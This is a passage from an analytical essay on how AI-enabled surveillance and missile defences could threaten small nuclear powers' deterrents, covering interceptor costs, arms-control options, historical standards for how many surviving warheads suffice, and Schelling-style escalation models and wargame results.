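Pimpale's forecast of AI progress already looks cautious. He expected AI in the early 2030s to handle software tasks lasting several days, and current models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The doubtful steps in his argument are the later ones, which involve factories, launches and tests.

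### Factories and rockets

If AI did all the research, administration and sales work at those two companies for free, their costs would fall to 31 to 51 per cent of the present level. For them to fall to a tenth, the remaining manufacturing and launch costs would also have to drop by 70 to 80 per cent. Some of those costs are for engineers and overpriced parts, as Pimpale says, but some are for welding, metal and fuel.

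The cost of design also matters less in a long production run. A $1 billion design programme adds $10 million to the price of each of 100 interceptors, but only $10,000 to the price of each of 100,000. Pimpale recognises that mass production is the main uncertainty, because factory workers hold much of the necessary knowledge and nobody has written it down.

Pimpale thinks AI could cut the price of an American ground-based interceptor from $70 million to $3 million. Each interceptor has about a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. If failures are independent, firing eight at each of the 40 warheads on a British submarine would give a 94 per cent chance of stopping them all. The 320 interceptors would cost $22 billion now and about $1 billion at Pimpale's price. But their silos would cost another $6.7 billion, at $21 million each, and AI can't do the construction work. Pimpale suggests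 sharing each silo among several interceptors.

Decoys would further raise the attacker's costs. Fetter and Sankaran (2022) note in *Defending the United States* that the American system has never been shown to defeat simple countermeasures, which cost very little compared with developing a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile. A small power that can afford such a missile can therefore also afford decoys. If each warhead came with four convincing decoys, the attacker would need 1,600 interceptors instead of 320.

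Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile before it released any decoys. But only those passing near the launch site can reach it in time, so the attacker needs hundreds or thousands in orbit for each missile in a salvo. Pimpale assumes 10,000 per missile. In its study of President Trump's planned Golden Dome missile shield, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 7,800 interceptors could engage ten missiles at once, or 780 per missile, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*.

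Pimpale puts the cost of 100,000 interceptors at about $20 billion, half of it for launches at $100 a kilogram. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) gives the current price of a Falcon 9 launch as about $4,200 a kilogram. At that price, launching all 100,000 of Pimpale's one-tonne interceptors would cost $420 billion. The next table shows what the attacker would pay to counter one more missile in a salvo. The first row assumes that each interceptor costs $1 million to build, roughly what Pimpale estimates for a similar American design of the 1980s.

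| | Each interceptor in orbit | 780 for each missile | 10,000 for each missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current launch price | $5.2 million | $4.1 billion | $52 billion |
| Pimpale's forecast | $0.2 million | $156 million | $2 billion |

Suppose a mobile missile with its launcher and warhead costs the defender $50 million, and one in ten survives a first strike. Each additional surviving missile then costs the defender $500 million. At current prices, the attacker would have to pay at least eight times that much to stop it. At the prices Pimpale forecasts, the attacker might pay a third as much as the defender or four times as much. So even if his forecast is right, the attacker may still have to pay more than the defender unless the first strike has already destroyed most of the force.

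Interceptors in low orbit also have to be replaced. Stein and colleagues expect about a fifth to fall out of orbit or fail each year. Replacing that share of 100,000 interceptors would take about 1,100 Falcon 9 launches a year. The general in charge of Golden Dome said outside estimates of its cost simply multiply the price of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). But he has also conceded that the space-based interceptors may be too expensive to build, Defense One reported.

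A small power can make interceptors that target missiles while their engines are burning less effective by using missiles that burn out sooner. North Korea's liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds. An interceptor that travels at 4 kilometres a second and starts 45 seconds after the missile's launch can reach it from 976 kilometres away. Against a solid-fuel missile like Russia's Topol, which burns for 186 seconds, the interceptor's reach falls to 564 kilometres, and the attacker needs about three times as many interceptors. AI could help the attacker by identifying the launch faster. Starting after 15 seconds instead of 45 would reduce the number of interceptors needed against the solid-fuel missile by about a third, but would leave people almost no time to check that it wasn't a peaceful space launch.

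### A strike that nobody can rehearse

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, make the sceptical case. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, they accepted that AI could make launchers and submarines easier to track, but doubted that any leader could be sure of finding every weapon. They also argued that a defender doesn't need equally good AI to make an attacker unsure.

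Testing is the part of Pimpale's plan that is hardest to make cheaper. An attacker would need about 1,500 realistic trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that its system had the 99.8 per cent success rate needed against 50 launchers. AI can run millions of simulations, but they depend on the attacker's guesses about how real crews would hide. An attacker can practise finding launchers in peacetime without firing at them, but that would test only part of the system.

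Pimpale thinks the country leading in AI would win by adapting faster. He estimates that building a surveillance network would take two to four years and missile defences three to five, while a defender could cover roads and build decoys within months. He puts America's lead over China in AI at about seven months. If the lead stayed that short, China would have equally good AI long before the United States finished building either system. His argument therefore depends on a much larger lead, which he thinks could develop as AI speeds up its own improvement.

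Winter-Levy argues that other countries would notice thousands of new satellites or sensors, but might not notice better software for reading data the attacker already has. A defender could then believe its launchers were safe and delay countermeasures. Pimpale similarly suggests a country could secretly turn communications satellites into radar receivers.

Defenders don't always react quickly. Winter-Levy cited research suggesting that the Soviet Union was slow to respond when the United States became good at tracking its submarines. The two sceptics also focus mainly on Russia and China, which can spend heavily on backup systems. Pakistan and North Korea have less room for error, so they are safer buying decoys and covers before they know they need them.

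### Whose money, and whose satellites?

Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could attempt what he describes, and he mostly leaves the six smaller powers out of his analysis. He says the same tactics would work against them and that all six lack a strong AI industry, though this is less true of Britain and France than of North Korea. He also writes that only Russia and China have mobile intercontinental missiles, but North Korea has them too.

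If Pimpale is right about which countries could build the full system, the danger varies greatly among small nuclear powers. Britain and France mainly fear Russia, which he expects to lag in AI. Only North Korea and India face one of the two countries that might build it, and China has less reason to attack India's nuclear force than the United States has to attack North Korea's.

A powerful patron can reduce the danger. China could warn Pakistan of Indian preparations, for example, and Britain relies partly on American satellites for warning of missile launches. This help costs the recipient little, but the patron can withdraw it in a crisis. Pimpale warns that using another country's AI for military work is a security risk, and a small power that used it to test its camouflage might reveal the camouflage's weaknesses.

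A government can test its camouflage more safely by buying commercial satellite images that happen to include its launchers and running freely available recognition software on its own computers to analyze them. The attacker's software may be better, but a disguise that fails this test will probably fail against the attacker too. Open models currently trail the best ones by months, though Pimpale expects Russia's models to be several years behind by the mid-2030s.

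Budgets still limit what a small power can do to stay hidden. Decoys need drivers, and crews who practise hiding need fuel and spare parts. Building more missiles attracts more political support than building sheds, but may do less to help the force survive. Bracken warned that countries would build up their arsenals to offset better tracking, leading to arms races. Winter-Levy expects the same, and adds that driving launchers faster would raise the risk of accidents.

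### Agreements not to look

An agreement could be cheaper for both sides than this competition. Countries could promise not to follow each other's missile submarines, or set aside sanctuaries, areas of sea where neither side hunts them. Pimpale also suggests caps on satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. The main precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which eventually limited the United States and the Soviet Union to one site each, with up to 100 interceptors, according to Anixneuseis' *US Ballistic Missile Defenses 2019*. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew.

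A sanctuary could backfire if the other side cheated. In the earlier Atlantic example, 16 Russian submarines with a detection range of 3 kilometres had a 13 per cent chance of finding a British boat within two months. If Britain kept its boat inside a sanctuary of 500,000 square kilometres, the chance would rise to 94 per cent. Britain could watch the smaller area more closely, but a quiet intruder might still get in. Under a ban on following submarines anywhere, Russia would not learn where to look, but Britain would struggle to prove a violation.

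The stronger side may also see no reason to sign an agreement. Pimpale argues that a country whose lead is growing can expect better terms later, so the weaker side has to offer more than the present balance of power seems to justify. China could offer the United States limits on Chinese satellites and AI, but North Korea could offer little beyond limits on its missiles and warheads, and accepting those limits would make it depend even more on American promises.

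Pimpale suggests that the leader could make such promises believable by agreeing to hand over advanced military technology if it broke the agreement. Few governments, however, would share their best missile designs or AI models with North Korea. AI inspectors could also examine secret sites and then have their memories erased. Both ideas would require the weaker side to trust technology that its opponent understood better.

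India and Pakistan have a better chance of reaching a modest agreement, because each has mobile launchers that the other could threaten. Since 1992 they have exchanged annual lists of nuclear facilities they have promised not to attack. They could also agree not to fly surveillance drones near missile garrisons, and each side could check compliance with its own radar. But India would probably refuse while Pakistan kept nuclear and conventional missiles at the same bases, because it would want to use the drones to watch the conventional ones.

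## How many surviving warheads are enough

Decoys, sheds and submarines help more of a government's warheads survive an attack, but the government still has to decide how many it needs. It must estimate how many would reach their targets, which is mostly arithmetic. It must also judge how many would deter an opponent from attacking, which depends on what that opponent's leaders value. Proposed answers to this second question have ranged from one warhead to several hundred.

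### From the arsenal to the target

The number of delivered warheads is a product of five terms:

delivered warheads = arsenal × share available × share surviving × reliability × share penetrating defences

A warhead is available if it is on a launcher that can fire it, which excludes warheads in depots or on submarines under repair. Reliability is the chance that the missile and warhead both work. Suppose a country has 100 warheads and 60% are available. If 30% of those 60 survive, 18 are left. With 80% reliability, about 14 of them work, and if 70% of those get through, about 10 arrive. If the attacker's better targeting halves the share that survives, about five arrive.

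Halving any other term would have the same effect on the average. An attacker that can't find more launchers could improve its missile defences instead, and a defender can make up for a loss in one term by improving another. If a country that keeps its warheads in depots had only 30 per cent of them available when an attack came, raising that to 90 per cent would triple the number delivered without adding any warheads, but it would also mean giving crews assembled weapons in peacetime.

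Counting these losses goes back at least to the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter. A journalist had argued that ten hydrogen bombs on ten old bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) replied that the bombs would probably never arrive. Even if the bombers sat in very strong shelters at ten separate places, he put the chance that any would survive such an attack at about one in a million. That estimate assumed the attacker knew where the shelters were, so it has little bearing on a force that hides. Wohlstetter also listed a step that the formula leaves out, deciding to retaliate and getting the order to the crews. If the order has a 50 per cent chance of getting through, the country in the example delivers either about ten warheads or none.

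A few pessimistic assumptions, multiplied together, can leave very few usable warheads. In 1964, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Myth of Overkill* gave a hypothetical case in which an attack hit 90 per cent of America's forces, only 30 per cent of the rest worked, and Soviet defences shot down 70 per cent of those. About 1 per cent of the original force would arrive. Cimbala and Korb (2024) modelled American and Russian forces on high alert and produced much more favourable figures. With 500 deployed warheads each, more than 300 American or 200 Russian ones could survive and retaliate. Their calculation starts from deployed weapons, so it leaves out the warheads in storage that make up much of some small arsenals.

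British files contain estimates for several of these terms. *Unacceptable Damage* (Ainslie 2013) reports that in 1965 the Ministry of Defence expected one submarine to deliver 13 of its 16 Polaris missiles. A 1967 study assumed that three-quarters of the missiles would work and found a 96 per cent chance that two submarines could hit 20 cities if there were no effective missile defences. That is also the chance that at least 20 of their 32 missiles would work. Defences were much harder to judge, and in 1973 officials put the chance that 12 warheads would get through to Moscow at between 45 and 88 per cent.

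Missile reliability is still uncertain. The forum post *british nuclear weapons* notes that Britain's last two missile tests both failed. If the missile works 80 per cent of the time, two tests would both fail only 4 per cent of the time. But the United States has tested the same type of missile far more often, so two British failures shouldn't change the estimate of its reliability much unless they reveal a fault in Britain's own equipment or procedures.

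At the reliability and penetration rates used above, about 22 of the 40 warheads on Britain's patrolling boat would arrive if the boat survived.

### What governments have counted as enough

McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, set one of the lowest standards. He argued that any real political leader would see a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one city as "a catastrophic blunder", and that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". Payne (2013), in *Minimum Deterrence*, quotes these lines to argue against them.

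Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, used a much higher standard called assured destruction. It required the United States to absorb a Soviet first strike and then destroy a fixed share of the Soviet population and industry. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), McNamara began with 25 to 30 per cent of the population and two-thirds of industry, then lowered the figures to 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, he said that 400 delivered warheads would destroy more than a third of the population and half of industry.

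Those 400 warheads had yields of about one megaton each. The area a warhead destroys grows with roughly the two-thirds power of its yield, so a 100-kiloton warhead destroys about 22 per cent as much area as a one-megaton one. Matching McNamara's 400 would take about 1,860 of the smaller warheads. That is far more than the six small nuclear powers have between them, so none could come close to his standard against a country the size of the Soviet Union.

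McNamara's standard did not fully determine the size of his forces either. Bundy later wrote that McNamara bought 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find the number acceptably large, and that he could not have shown that the country needed that many.

Britain changed its standard repeatedly. In 1959 officials proposed being able to hit 40 Soviet cities, which would have taken 44 one-megaton warheads and killed about 38 million people. The group's chairman thought this excessive and suggested ten, and ministers settled on 15. In 1962 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee concluded that the loss of 20 cities would be unacceptable to Soviet leaders. It added that losing the five largest, including Moscow, would put them at an unacceptable disadvantage against the United States. The five-city standard became known as the Moscow criterion. One Polaris submarine could meet it, while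 hitting 20 cities required two.

In 1972 defence officials reinterpreted the criterion to mean that Britain should be able to penetrate the missile defences around Moscow. They reasoned that the Soviet Union had shown what it valued most by building those defences. By 1976 missiles from a single submarine in the Atlantic were no longer certain to get through.

A group under Sir Antony Duff, a senior Foreign Office official, reconsidered the question in 1978. Its work became part of the Duff-Mason report on replacing Polaris, which offered these options:

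| Option | Targets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Soviet command centres in and around Moscow, including bunkers |
| 2 | Moscow, Leningrad and two other large cities |
| 3a | Ten cities, excluding Moscow |
| 3b | 30 targets outside Moscow, with one warhead on each |

The group thought any of these options would be adequate, but that attacking the command centres would deter most reliably. That option needed about twice as many warheads as any other. For the city options, the planners counted a city as broken down once 40 per cent of its buildings had severe structural damage. They expected that much damage to kill at least 40 per cent of the city's people.

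David Owen, the foreign secretary, thought much less would do and proposed a threat to kill one million people anywhere in the Soviet Union. Michael Quinlan, a senior defence ministry official, rejected this as far too little. According to Defence IQ's *Trident Strike Needed 'To Kill 10M Russians'*, he argued that Soviet leaders might not believe a country would choose "incineration rather than subjugation" to do such modest damage. Britain would expect to be destroyed if it retaliated, so he thought the threat had to be large enough to make that choice believable. A larger threat doesn't obviously solve this problem, because retaliating would be just as suicidal whether it killed one million people or ten million.

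Ainslie, who campaigned against British nuclear weapons, argues that the choice of weapon often shaped the standard. The navy had picked Trident in 1977, before Duff's study began. Quinlan later wrote that planners had mostly assessed what a force could do and then considered whether that was enough. The British standards are therefore better evidence of what officials could afford and justify within government than of what would have deterred the Soviet Union.

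French, Indian and Pakistani standards are vaguer. France threatens unacceptable damage to an attacker's political, economic and military centres of power. India's doctrine calls for a credible minimum deterrent and promises massive retaliation meant to inflict unacceptable damage. Pakistan combines credible minimum deterrence with "full spectrum deterrence", which means having nuclear options for targets ranging from battlefield forces to distant cities. None of the three says how many warheads this takes. India still describes its deterrent as a minimum, although its arsenal has grown about fivefold since it published its doctrine.

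### The case for low numbers and the case against

In *Revisiting 'Minimal Nuclear Deterrence'* (2022), SIPRI researcher Tytti Erästö argues that a small arsenal can deter if enough of it can survive an attack, and that survival depends mainly on the type of weapon and how a country deploys it, and less on the number. Most nuclear powers already keep arsenals in the low hundreds or below. Erästö cites proposals that would leave the United States with between 311 and 1,000 warheads, and a remark that in theory a country needs only two, one that the enemy might destroy and one that the enemy knows it can't.

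The numbers in this debate often refer to different things. McNamara's 400 are delivered warheads, the 311 are a whole arsenal, and one estimate that Payne quotes is for ten to 100 "survivable" warheads. If only a tenth of an arsenal arrived, as in the example above, an arsenal of 311 would deliver 31 warheads. Someone who wants 30 delivered warheads and someone who wants an arsenal of 300 may therefore agree.

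*The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (Blair, Sleight and Foley, 2018), a joint project of Princeton University and the disarmament group Global Zero, makes the most detailed of the low proposals. It counts 445 targets, including leadership facilities, power plants, oil refineries and transport networks, but excludes enemy nuclear forces. It assumes that conventional weapons and cyber attacks could deal with 30 per cent of the targets, leaving about 312 for nuclear warheads. Three American submarines at sea would carry 384 warheads, so about 81 per cent of them would have to arrive to cover the remaining targets.

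The plan by Blair and colleagues would use nuclear weapons only for deterrence, yet it puts more warheads at sea than France has in total. It also keeps 40 bombers with 450 warheads in reserve in case an enemy learns to find submarines. Blair and colleagues want all nuclear states to accept a limit of 300 later.

Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official who heads the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, rejects the idea of a fixed small number. In *Why US Nuclear Force Numbers Matter* (2016), he argues that nobody knows how many warheads will deter a given leader, and that the number changes with the opponent and circumstances. Leaders have knowingly risked the destruction of their societies for goals they valued more. Some may care most about their own survival and their instruments of power, which are often in bunkers and take more warheads to destroy. An unexpected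 fault could also disable one type of weapon, so a country needs several types.

Payne is right that nobody can know how many warheads are enough, but the same uncertainty applies to large arsenals. He concedes that his own approach also involves speculation about how opponents think. He prefers it because having too few weapons could lead to nuclear war. But that reasoning sets no limit on how many warheads a government should add, and it leaves out how rivals might respond.

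Several of Payne's arguments also concern duties that most small powers don't have. The United States promises to protect more than 30 allies and wants to deter several opponents at once, while Pakistan mainly wants to deter India. But his worry about a single fault applies more strongly to Britain than to the United States, because all of Britain's warheads depend on one type of missile.

Payne (2013) also points out that if a few warheads are enough to deter, North Korea can deter the United States. North Korea is counting on this, and Payne presents it as a danger because it might encourage other countries to build nuclear weapons.

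### Certain retaliation and an attacker's doubt

Much of the disagreement comes from two different ideas of what a small force must achieve. Under assured retaliation, the defender must be confident of delivering a certain number of warheads after an attack. Under first-strike uncertainty, which Erästö takes from research on China's nuclear forces, the attacker only has to doubt that it can destroy the defender's whole force. The defender may therefore deter an attack even if it would quite likely lose all its weapons in one.

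A simple model shows how much doubt is needed to deter an attack. Let q be the attacker's estimate of its chance of total success, G what it would gain, and L what it would lose if any warhead arrived. Attacking looks worthwhile only if qG > (1 − q)L, or q > L/(L + G). If the loss would be 19 times the gain, the attacker must be more than 95 per cent sure of total success. Bundy thought no gain could justify losing a city, which would push the required confidence close to 100 per cent. The model assumes the attacker would lose nothing by waiting.

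The next table shows how large an arsenal each standard would require. It treats each warhead's fate as independent and uses the 10 and 5 per cent delivery rates from the 100-warhead example.

| Standard | Average number delivered | Arsenal needed if 10% arrive | Arsenal needed if 5% arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker has a 10% doubt that it will stop every warhead | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Defender is 95% sure of delivering at least 1 | 3 | 30 | 60 |
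| Defender is 95% sure of delivering at least 10 | 16 | 160 | 310 |
| Defender is 95% sure of delivering at least 30 | 40 | 390 | 780 |
| Defender is 95% sure of delivering at least 400 | 434 | 4,300 | 8,600 |

If better targeting halves the survival rate, the arsenal needed doubles under every standard, but this is a much greater threat to states with ambitious standards. A country that wants to be sure of delivering one warhead would still have enough, since each of the six already has about 60 or more. A country that wants to be sure of delivering ten would need 310, which is more than any of the six has.

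The first row is too optimistic. An attacker that knew its opponent had only one or two warheads could devote all its satellites, spies and aircraft to finding them, and the chance of one arriving would soon fall below 5 per cent. The attacker would stay in doubt longer if it didn't know how many launchers or bases its opponent had.

Another weakness of first-strike uncertainty is that it depends entirely on what the attacker believes. Wohlstetter criticised military writers who relied on the many uncertainties of nuclear war to deter an attack. He pointed out that the attacker and defender are uncertain about different things, since the attacker knows how accurate its own missiles are and can choose when to strike. A defender today may not know whether its opponent's software finds 50 or 95 per cent of its launchers, but the opponent may have a fairly good idea.

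AI could make an attacker more confident without reducing the number of warheads that would survive an attack. Suppose a program labels 50 sites as launchers and reports 99 per cent confidence in each. A leader might conclude that the target list was nearly perfect, although those scores do not account for launchers the program missed. A careful analyst would explain this, but the defender cannot know whether the leader would listen.

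### What each of the six seems to rely on

The next table gives each country's standard, inferred from its statements and forces. SIPRI notes that Britain has become more ambiguous since the Cold War about what its submarines must be able to threaten.

| State | Standard it appears to rely on | Effect of better targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Assured retaliation by one submarine | About 22 warheads arrive or none, depending on whether an enemy finds the boat |
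| France | Assured retaliation that does unacceptable damage | About 45 arrive from a surviving boat; aircraft may add a few if it is lost |
| India | Assured, massive retaliation against Pakistan; mostly doubt against China | Pakistan could destroy more launchers in their garrisons; China's doubt could shrink |
| Pakistan | Assured retaliation against cities, plus battlefield options | With fewer survivors, it may have to give up one to keep the other |
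| North Korea | An attacker's doubt, plus a threat of automatic retaliation | Danger rises if the United States believes its target list is complete |
| Israel | An attacker's doubt, with no declared standard | Little for now, since Iran could not destroy the whole force even if it found it |

Pakistan's position is probably the most demanding. It needs some surviving warheads for Indian cities and others for Indian troops, and it can't easily use the same weapons for both because the Nasr can't reach most large cities. A loss that would leave North Korea's threat intact could remove one of Pakistan's options.

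North Korea's standard is easier to meet because the United States would gain little from an attack compared with losing a city, and because Seoul is close to North Korean launchers. But North Korea's deterrent depends heavily on how confident American and South Korean leaders are in their intelligence. If they believe North Korea has 60 warheads when it has 150, the other 90 would do nothing to deter them, although North Korea could still use those 90 to retaliate.

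### More warheads or more places to hide

Whether a country should add warheads or hiding places depends on the weakest term in the chain. Suppose it wants to deliver at least ten warheads, each submarine at sea has a 95 per cent chance of surviving, independently of the others, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of working. The table gives the country's chance of success against weak and strong missile defences.

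| Force at sea | Defences let 70% through | Defences let 20% through |
|---|---|---|
| One submarine with 40 warheads | 95% | 9% |
| One submarine with 80 warheads | 95% | 80% |
| Two submarines with 20 warheads each | 98% | 9% |
| Two submarines with 40 warheads each | Over 99% | 77% |

Against weak defences, doubling the warheads on one submarine from 40 to 80 does not reduce the chance of failure, but splitting the original 40 between two submarines halves it. Against strong defences, a second submarine helps very little unless it adds warheads, and putting all 80 on one submarine works slightly better than spreading them across two. The real chances of success would be somewhat lower in each case, because warheads on the same missile all fail if the missile does. France gives strong defences as one reason for its planned increase in warheads.

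For a country that relies on an attacker's doubt, hiding places are usually a better investment than more warheads, because another warhead adds no doubt if it sits in a depot the attacker already knows about. Even an empty shed adds doubt if it might contain a launcher.

Britain faced both problems when it planned its Trident fleet. Supporters of a fifth submarine argued that it would improve the force's chance of surviving Soviet submarine hunting, and that its missiles would help meet the Duff-Mason standards. Britain built four submarines and chose the more accurate D5 version of the missile. The defence ministry estimated that one D5 warhead could do as much damage to a bunker as four warheads on the older C4, so the added accuracy partly substituted for more warheads.

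Britain had already developed Chevaline to get through Moscow's defences in the meantime. This upgrade surrounded Polaris warheads with decoys, but it did not enter service until 1982. Until then, when only one submarine was at sea, planners aimed at five or ten cities without missile defences. This required no new warheads or submarines, but Quinlan would accept it only as a temporary arrangement because he thought the Soviet Union would notice if Britain permanently gave up the ability to hit Moscow.

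## How fear of being found can lead to early use

A government that doubts that enough of its warheads would survive an attack has a reason to fire some of them before it. Several steps come between that doubt and a launch, and the process can be interrupted at each one.

| Step | What drives it | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The government believes an opponent can find its forces | New satellites, boasts about AI, launchers lost in a war | Tests of its own camouflage |
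| It expects an attack | A crisis; ships and aircraft on the move | Surveillance that finds no preparations; a hotline |
| It disperses or alerts its forces early | Launchers in known garages | Forces that are safe where they are |
| It delegates authority to fire | Fear of losing contact with crews | Backup communications; locks that need a code |
| It has less time to decide | Short missile flights; faster warning software | Forces that can absorb an attack and fire later |
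| It uses nuclear weapons | Belief that an attack is about to land | Consultation; a clear option to hold fire |

If each step had a 50 per cent chance of leading to the next, about 3 per cent of such scares would end in nuclear use; at 70 per cent, about 17 per cent would. These odds are invented, and in practice the steps influence one another. Early dispersal, for example, may lead an opponent to alert its own forces, which makes an attack seem more likely. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) found that experts disagree profoundly about how crises escalate, but it identified alerting as a step worth making less likely.

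### When early use looks better than waiting

Let E be the loss a government expects if it uses nuclear weapons early, and A the loss it expects if it waits and the opponent attacks. If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. If q is the believed chance of an imminent attack, waiting costs qA on average, so early use looks better only when

q > E / A

If early use would bring a loss (E) of 90 and being attacked first would bring a loss of 100, the government would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that an attack was coming to justify early use. If E were 50, it would have to be more than 50 per cent sure. E is usually high for a small power because its few warheads could not disarm the United States, Russia or China, which would retaliate. E would be lower if a first strike could destroy much of the opponent's force, or if leaders thought that one warhead would frighten the opponent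 into stopping.

Vulnerability alone is not enough to make early use the better choice. Suppose a government is certain that an attack would destroy all its launchers, but sees only a 5 per cent chance of one this week. Its expected loss from waiting is 5, compared with 50 or 90 from early use. Vulnerability matters mainly because it can change q, the probability of attack, and A, the loss from being attacked. An exposed force is a more tempting target, which raises q, and being disarmed may make an attack worse for the victim, which would raise A. If A rose from 100 to 120 and E, the loss from early use, stayed at 90, the threshold for early use would fall from a 90 per cent chance of attack to 75 per cent.

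The rule leaves out other choices, such as dispersing the launchers or waiting an hour for better information. It also applies poorly when a conventional war is already wearing down the nuclear force. If an attacker destroys a tenth of the remaining launchers each day, a force of 50 shrinks to about 24 in a week, and its leaders face the same decision each day with fewer weapons. In an extract from *Arms and Influence* in Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic, noisy* (2026), the American economist Thomas Schelling warns that such a campaign might make the victim hurry to use its weapons before losing them.

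### Fear of the other side's fear

Schelling studied the problem earlier, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), and gave a full account in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). In his example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar in the dark. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

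Schelling found that each side's fear of a surprise attack does not keep increasing the other's if both calculate coolly and know the odds. In one version of his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If each side has a known 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, or any chance below 50 per cent, both still prefer to hold back. If one side's chance rises above 50 per cent, the other prefers to attack, the first side knows this, and both attack.

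Fear can build gradually if people fire out of nervousness or warning systems make mistakes. A government that thinks an attack is more likely will act on weaker evidence, so it is more likely to respond to a false alarm. Its opponent then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence. Suppose each side starts with a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake and adds half the chance it sees in the other. Both end up at 4 per cent, or at 20 per cent if each adds nine-tenths instead of half.

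Schelling concluded that a country can gain by making itself visibly worse at surprise attack, or even by paying to improve its opponent's warning system. India could do the first by keeping its drones away from Pakistani garrisons. An agreement to wait for stronger evidence would be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't see how much evidence a government will demand in a crisis.

In the RUSI essay *Unstable, Uncertain, Unaware*, Layhe applies Schelling's argument to the single submarine that Britain usually has at sea. Layhe expects submarines to stay hard to find in the open ocean but thinks drones could detect them in narrow passages and call in better trackers. An opponent that located the British submarine might strike first because it expected Britain to act. Britain would not know how much the opponent knew, and the opponent would understand this, so even a suspected weakness could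 be dangerous.

The danger from the Russian side is plausible, since Russia would have only one target to hit. The British side is weaker. Firing 40 warheads would not disarm Russia, so Britain's expected loss from early use is close to its loss from being attacked, and the threshold for early use is close to 100 per cent. A prime minister who suspected that a Russian submarine was following the boat could have the navy check, or send out a second boat if one was ready. If Britain didn't know that Russia had found its submarine, it would have no new reason to fire early. Layhe also cites Admiral John Gower, who said that hunting missile submarines had come to seem needlessly escalatory, although he accepted that new technology could change this.

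### How AI could change what leaders believe

A June 2025 SIPRI paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer identifies two ways AI outside nuclear weapon systems could contribute to escalation. First, better surveillance and more autonomous conventional weapons may threaten an opponent's nuclear forces, which gives the opponent a reason to fire first and may embolden the attacker. Second, decision-support software may mislead people interpreting a crisis, who may accept its output without checking it (automation bias), especially when they have little time.

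Software is much better at predicting where a missile will land than at judging whether a government intends to fire one, and q in the decision rule is largely a judgement about intentions.

Leaders who start with different beliefs will also interpret the same alert differently. A program might, for example, raise an alert on 95 per cent of the days when an opponent is preparing an attack, but also on 5 per cent of ordinary days.

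| Believed chance of attack before the alert | After the alert | Above the 50% threshold? | Above the 90% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | No | No |
| 20% | 83% | Yes | No |
| 40% | 93% | Yes | Yes |

If a second, independent program raised the same alert, the middle figure would rise from 83 to 99 per cent. But two programs that use the same satellite images or the same training data may make the same mistake, and the second alert would then add very little evidence. A leader who didn't know this could become far too confident.

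Better surveillance can also calm a crisis. If the same program finds nothing, a leader who had put the chance of attack at 20 per cent should lower it to about 1 per cent. Schelling makes a similar point about spies in a passage reprinted in the online post *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*. He cites the physicist Leo Szilard's suggestion that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity, because only they could convince its enemy that it was not preparing a surprise attack. Pakistan and North Korea have less access to such reassurance than India or the United States, unless China shares its satellite images with them. Surveillance is also less reassuring when an opponent always keeps missiles ready to fire, since there may be few preparations to see.

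*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat AI targeting even if the AI were superintelligent. An attacker who takes that argument seriously is less likely to strike, but the defender has to know about the attacker's doubts to be reassured by them. The paper adds that even unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to use nuclear weapons in a crisis.

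### What players did in simulated crises

The largest experiment on these questions found that confidence was more dangerous than fear. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 players in 115 teams act as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The organisers told some teams that the neighbour could hack their nuclear command network and block their launches. Other teams could do this to the neighbour, some had both the ability and the vulnerability, and the rest had neither.

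No team used nuclear weapons in the first, milder scenario. In the second, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

| Team's position | Teams that used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|
| Could hack the neighbour and was safe itself | 21% |
| Could hack the neighbour and was vulnerable itself | 11% |
| Was vulnerable and could not hack the neighbour | 0% |
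| Neither | 0% |

Among players whose teams were vulnerable but could not hack the neighbour, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. Teams that could hack the neighbour often combined hacking with conventional attacks on its nuclear forces. Several teams responded to vulnerability by delegating launch authority or automating retaliation, which created a different danger.

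These results are reassuring about panic, but the game could not test Schelling's spiral, because no live opponent reacted to a team's moves. A hacked network also differs from a launcher that an enemy has located. Teams may hold back if they think their missiles won't fire, but crews with working missiles and an attack on the way have a stronger reason to fire. Both countries in the game also had bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, so the game is a better model of a large power than of Pakistan.

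Another series of games also failed to show that a threat to nuclear forces drives decisions. The Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* describes 15 games simulating a war between the United States and China. Seven of the China teams used nuclear weapons, but America's ability to attack Chinese nuclear forces did not affect the China teams' decisions. Members of the American intelligence community played China, so the games show how American specialists expect Chinese leaders to behave.

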